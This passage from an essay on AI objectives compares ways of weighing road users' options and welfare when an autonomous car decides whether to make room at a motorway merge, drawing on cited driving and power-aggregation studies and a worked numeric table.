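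Finally, someone has to decide who is included in the sum. Four people with 1 bit each have a total of 0 bits, but if the machine leaves one out, the total rises to 0.42. Omitting anyone raises the total, unless that person has unlimited power. Heitzig and Potham keep the population fixed and warn that, on a large scale, questions will arise about future populations and who counts as human.

### Whose room should a car protect?

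All of these questions can arise at a single motorway merge. *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes the conflict between letting a vehicle merge and letting those already on the motorway hold an efficient speed. A car that slows to open a gap gives the merging driver room but takes room from the driver behind.

George and colleagues find the same conflict with Feasible Action-Space Reduction, their measure of how many manoeuvres one road user takes away from another. In one of their scenes, one road user approaches an agent from behind while another cuts across in front. Braking leaves more room for the one in front and less for the one behind, and accelerating does the reverse, so no change of speed is courteous to both.

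In *Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles that Sympathize with Human Drivers*, Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021) trained simulated cars to handle such a merge. Several automated cars had to cooperate to open a gap, some by speeding up and another by slowing the traffic behind it. Each car's reward had separate weights for its own driving, for other automated cars and for human drivers. The cars made merging safer and improved traffic flow, but too much altruism made the flow worse again.

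That reward measures how well people are doing, for instance by their speed, rather than how many options they have. It also favours some people over others. It includes a bonus when the merging vehicle gets in, and it gives human drivers less weight the further away they are and none if the car can't detect them. A driver well back in the queue may hardly count, even though braking can spread backwards through traffic.

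Who gives up room can also depend on who is most willing to yield. In *Learning-based social coordination to improve safety and robustness of cooperative autonomous vehicles* (2022), an automated car slowed down to help another vehicle merge when the human drivers around it were aggressive. When they were cautious, it sped up and left them to make room, because it had learned that they would let the vehicle in anyway.

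An options objective would need a rule for such cases. Suppose a car can slow down and raise a merging driver's feasible manoeuvres from 2 to 8, but each driver behind drops from 12 to 6. If every manoeuvre counts as a goal that the driver is sure to attain, a driver with $n$ manoeuvres has log₂ $n$ bits of power. The table shows what slowing down does to three possible totals:

| Drivers behind | Total manoeuvres | Total bits | Heitzig and Potham's total, with $\xi = 2$ |
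|---|---|---|---|
| One | 14, unchanged | Rises from 4.6 to 5.6 | Rises from 2.0 to 4.5 |
| Five | Falls from 62 to 38 | Falls from 18.9 to 15.9 | Rises from 1.8 to 2.7 |

With five drivers behind, the car slows down only under Heitzig and Potham's rule, because the merging driver has so little room to begin with. Under that rule, the car would stop making room if 12 or more drivers were behind it. The difference between the three rules is moral, since they all use the same facts about the road.

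None of these totals includes the car's own passenger. Some models of human driving have a setting for how much a driver weighs other people's losses against their own gain. In *Modeling lane-changing decisions with MOBIL*, this setting is called the "politeness factor". Suppose changing lanes would let a driver accelerate by an extra 1 metre per second squared but reduce the acceleration of the drivers behind by 1.2 in total. With a politeness factor of 0.5, that loss counts as 0.6, so the driver changes lanes. With a factor of 1, it counts as the full 1.2, so the driver stays in lane. *Collective behavior and emergent risks* (2017) describes a factor of 1 as the most considerate driver, and anything higher as altruism that benefits the vehicles behind but disadvantages the driver.

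A passenger might object to riding in an altruistic car, particularly if the sacrifice achieves nothing. In *When Altruism Meets Autonomy*, Wang, He and Li (2026) modelled a stretch of motorway where vehicles enter and leave close together. Automated cars choose their lanes to reduce total delay, and human drivers respond by choosing whichever lanes suit them. As the share of automated cars grows, total delay stays the same over wide ranges and falls only at certain thresholds, so adding one more altruistic car often doesn't reduce it.

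Counting the passenger's options would be a better guide than counting seconds, but not if the options counted were manoeuvres, because a passenger isn't steering and would have none to lose. The count should cover options like catching a train or changing the destination. A four-second delay barely affects these unless the train is about to leave, so a car that counted the passenger equally with everyone else could usually give way.

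Traffic law settles some of these conflicts by giving one party the right of way. Heitzig and Potham expect their machine to follow such norms without a separate rule, because people plan around them and would lose power if the machine broke them. Where the law leaves a merge to the drivers' courtesy, the manufacturer has to choose how much weight to give the passenger relative to the drivers behind, and only the passenger is its customer.
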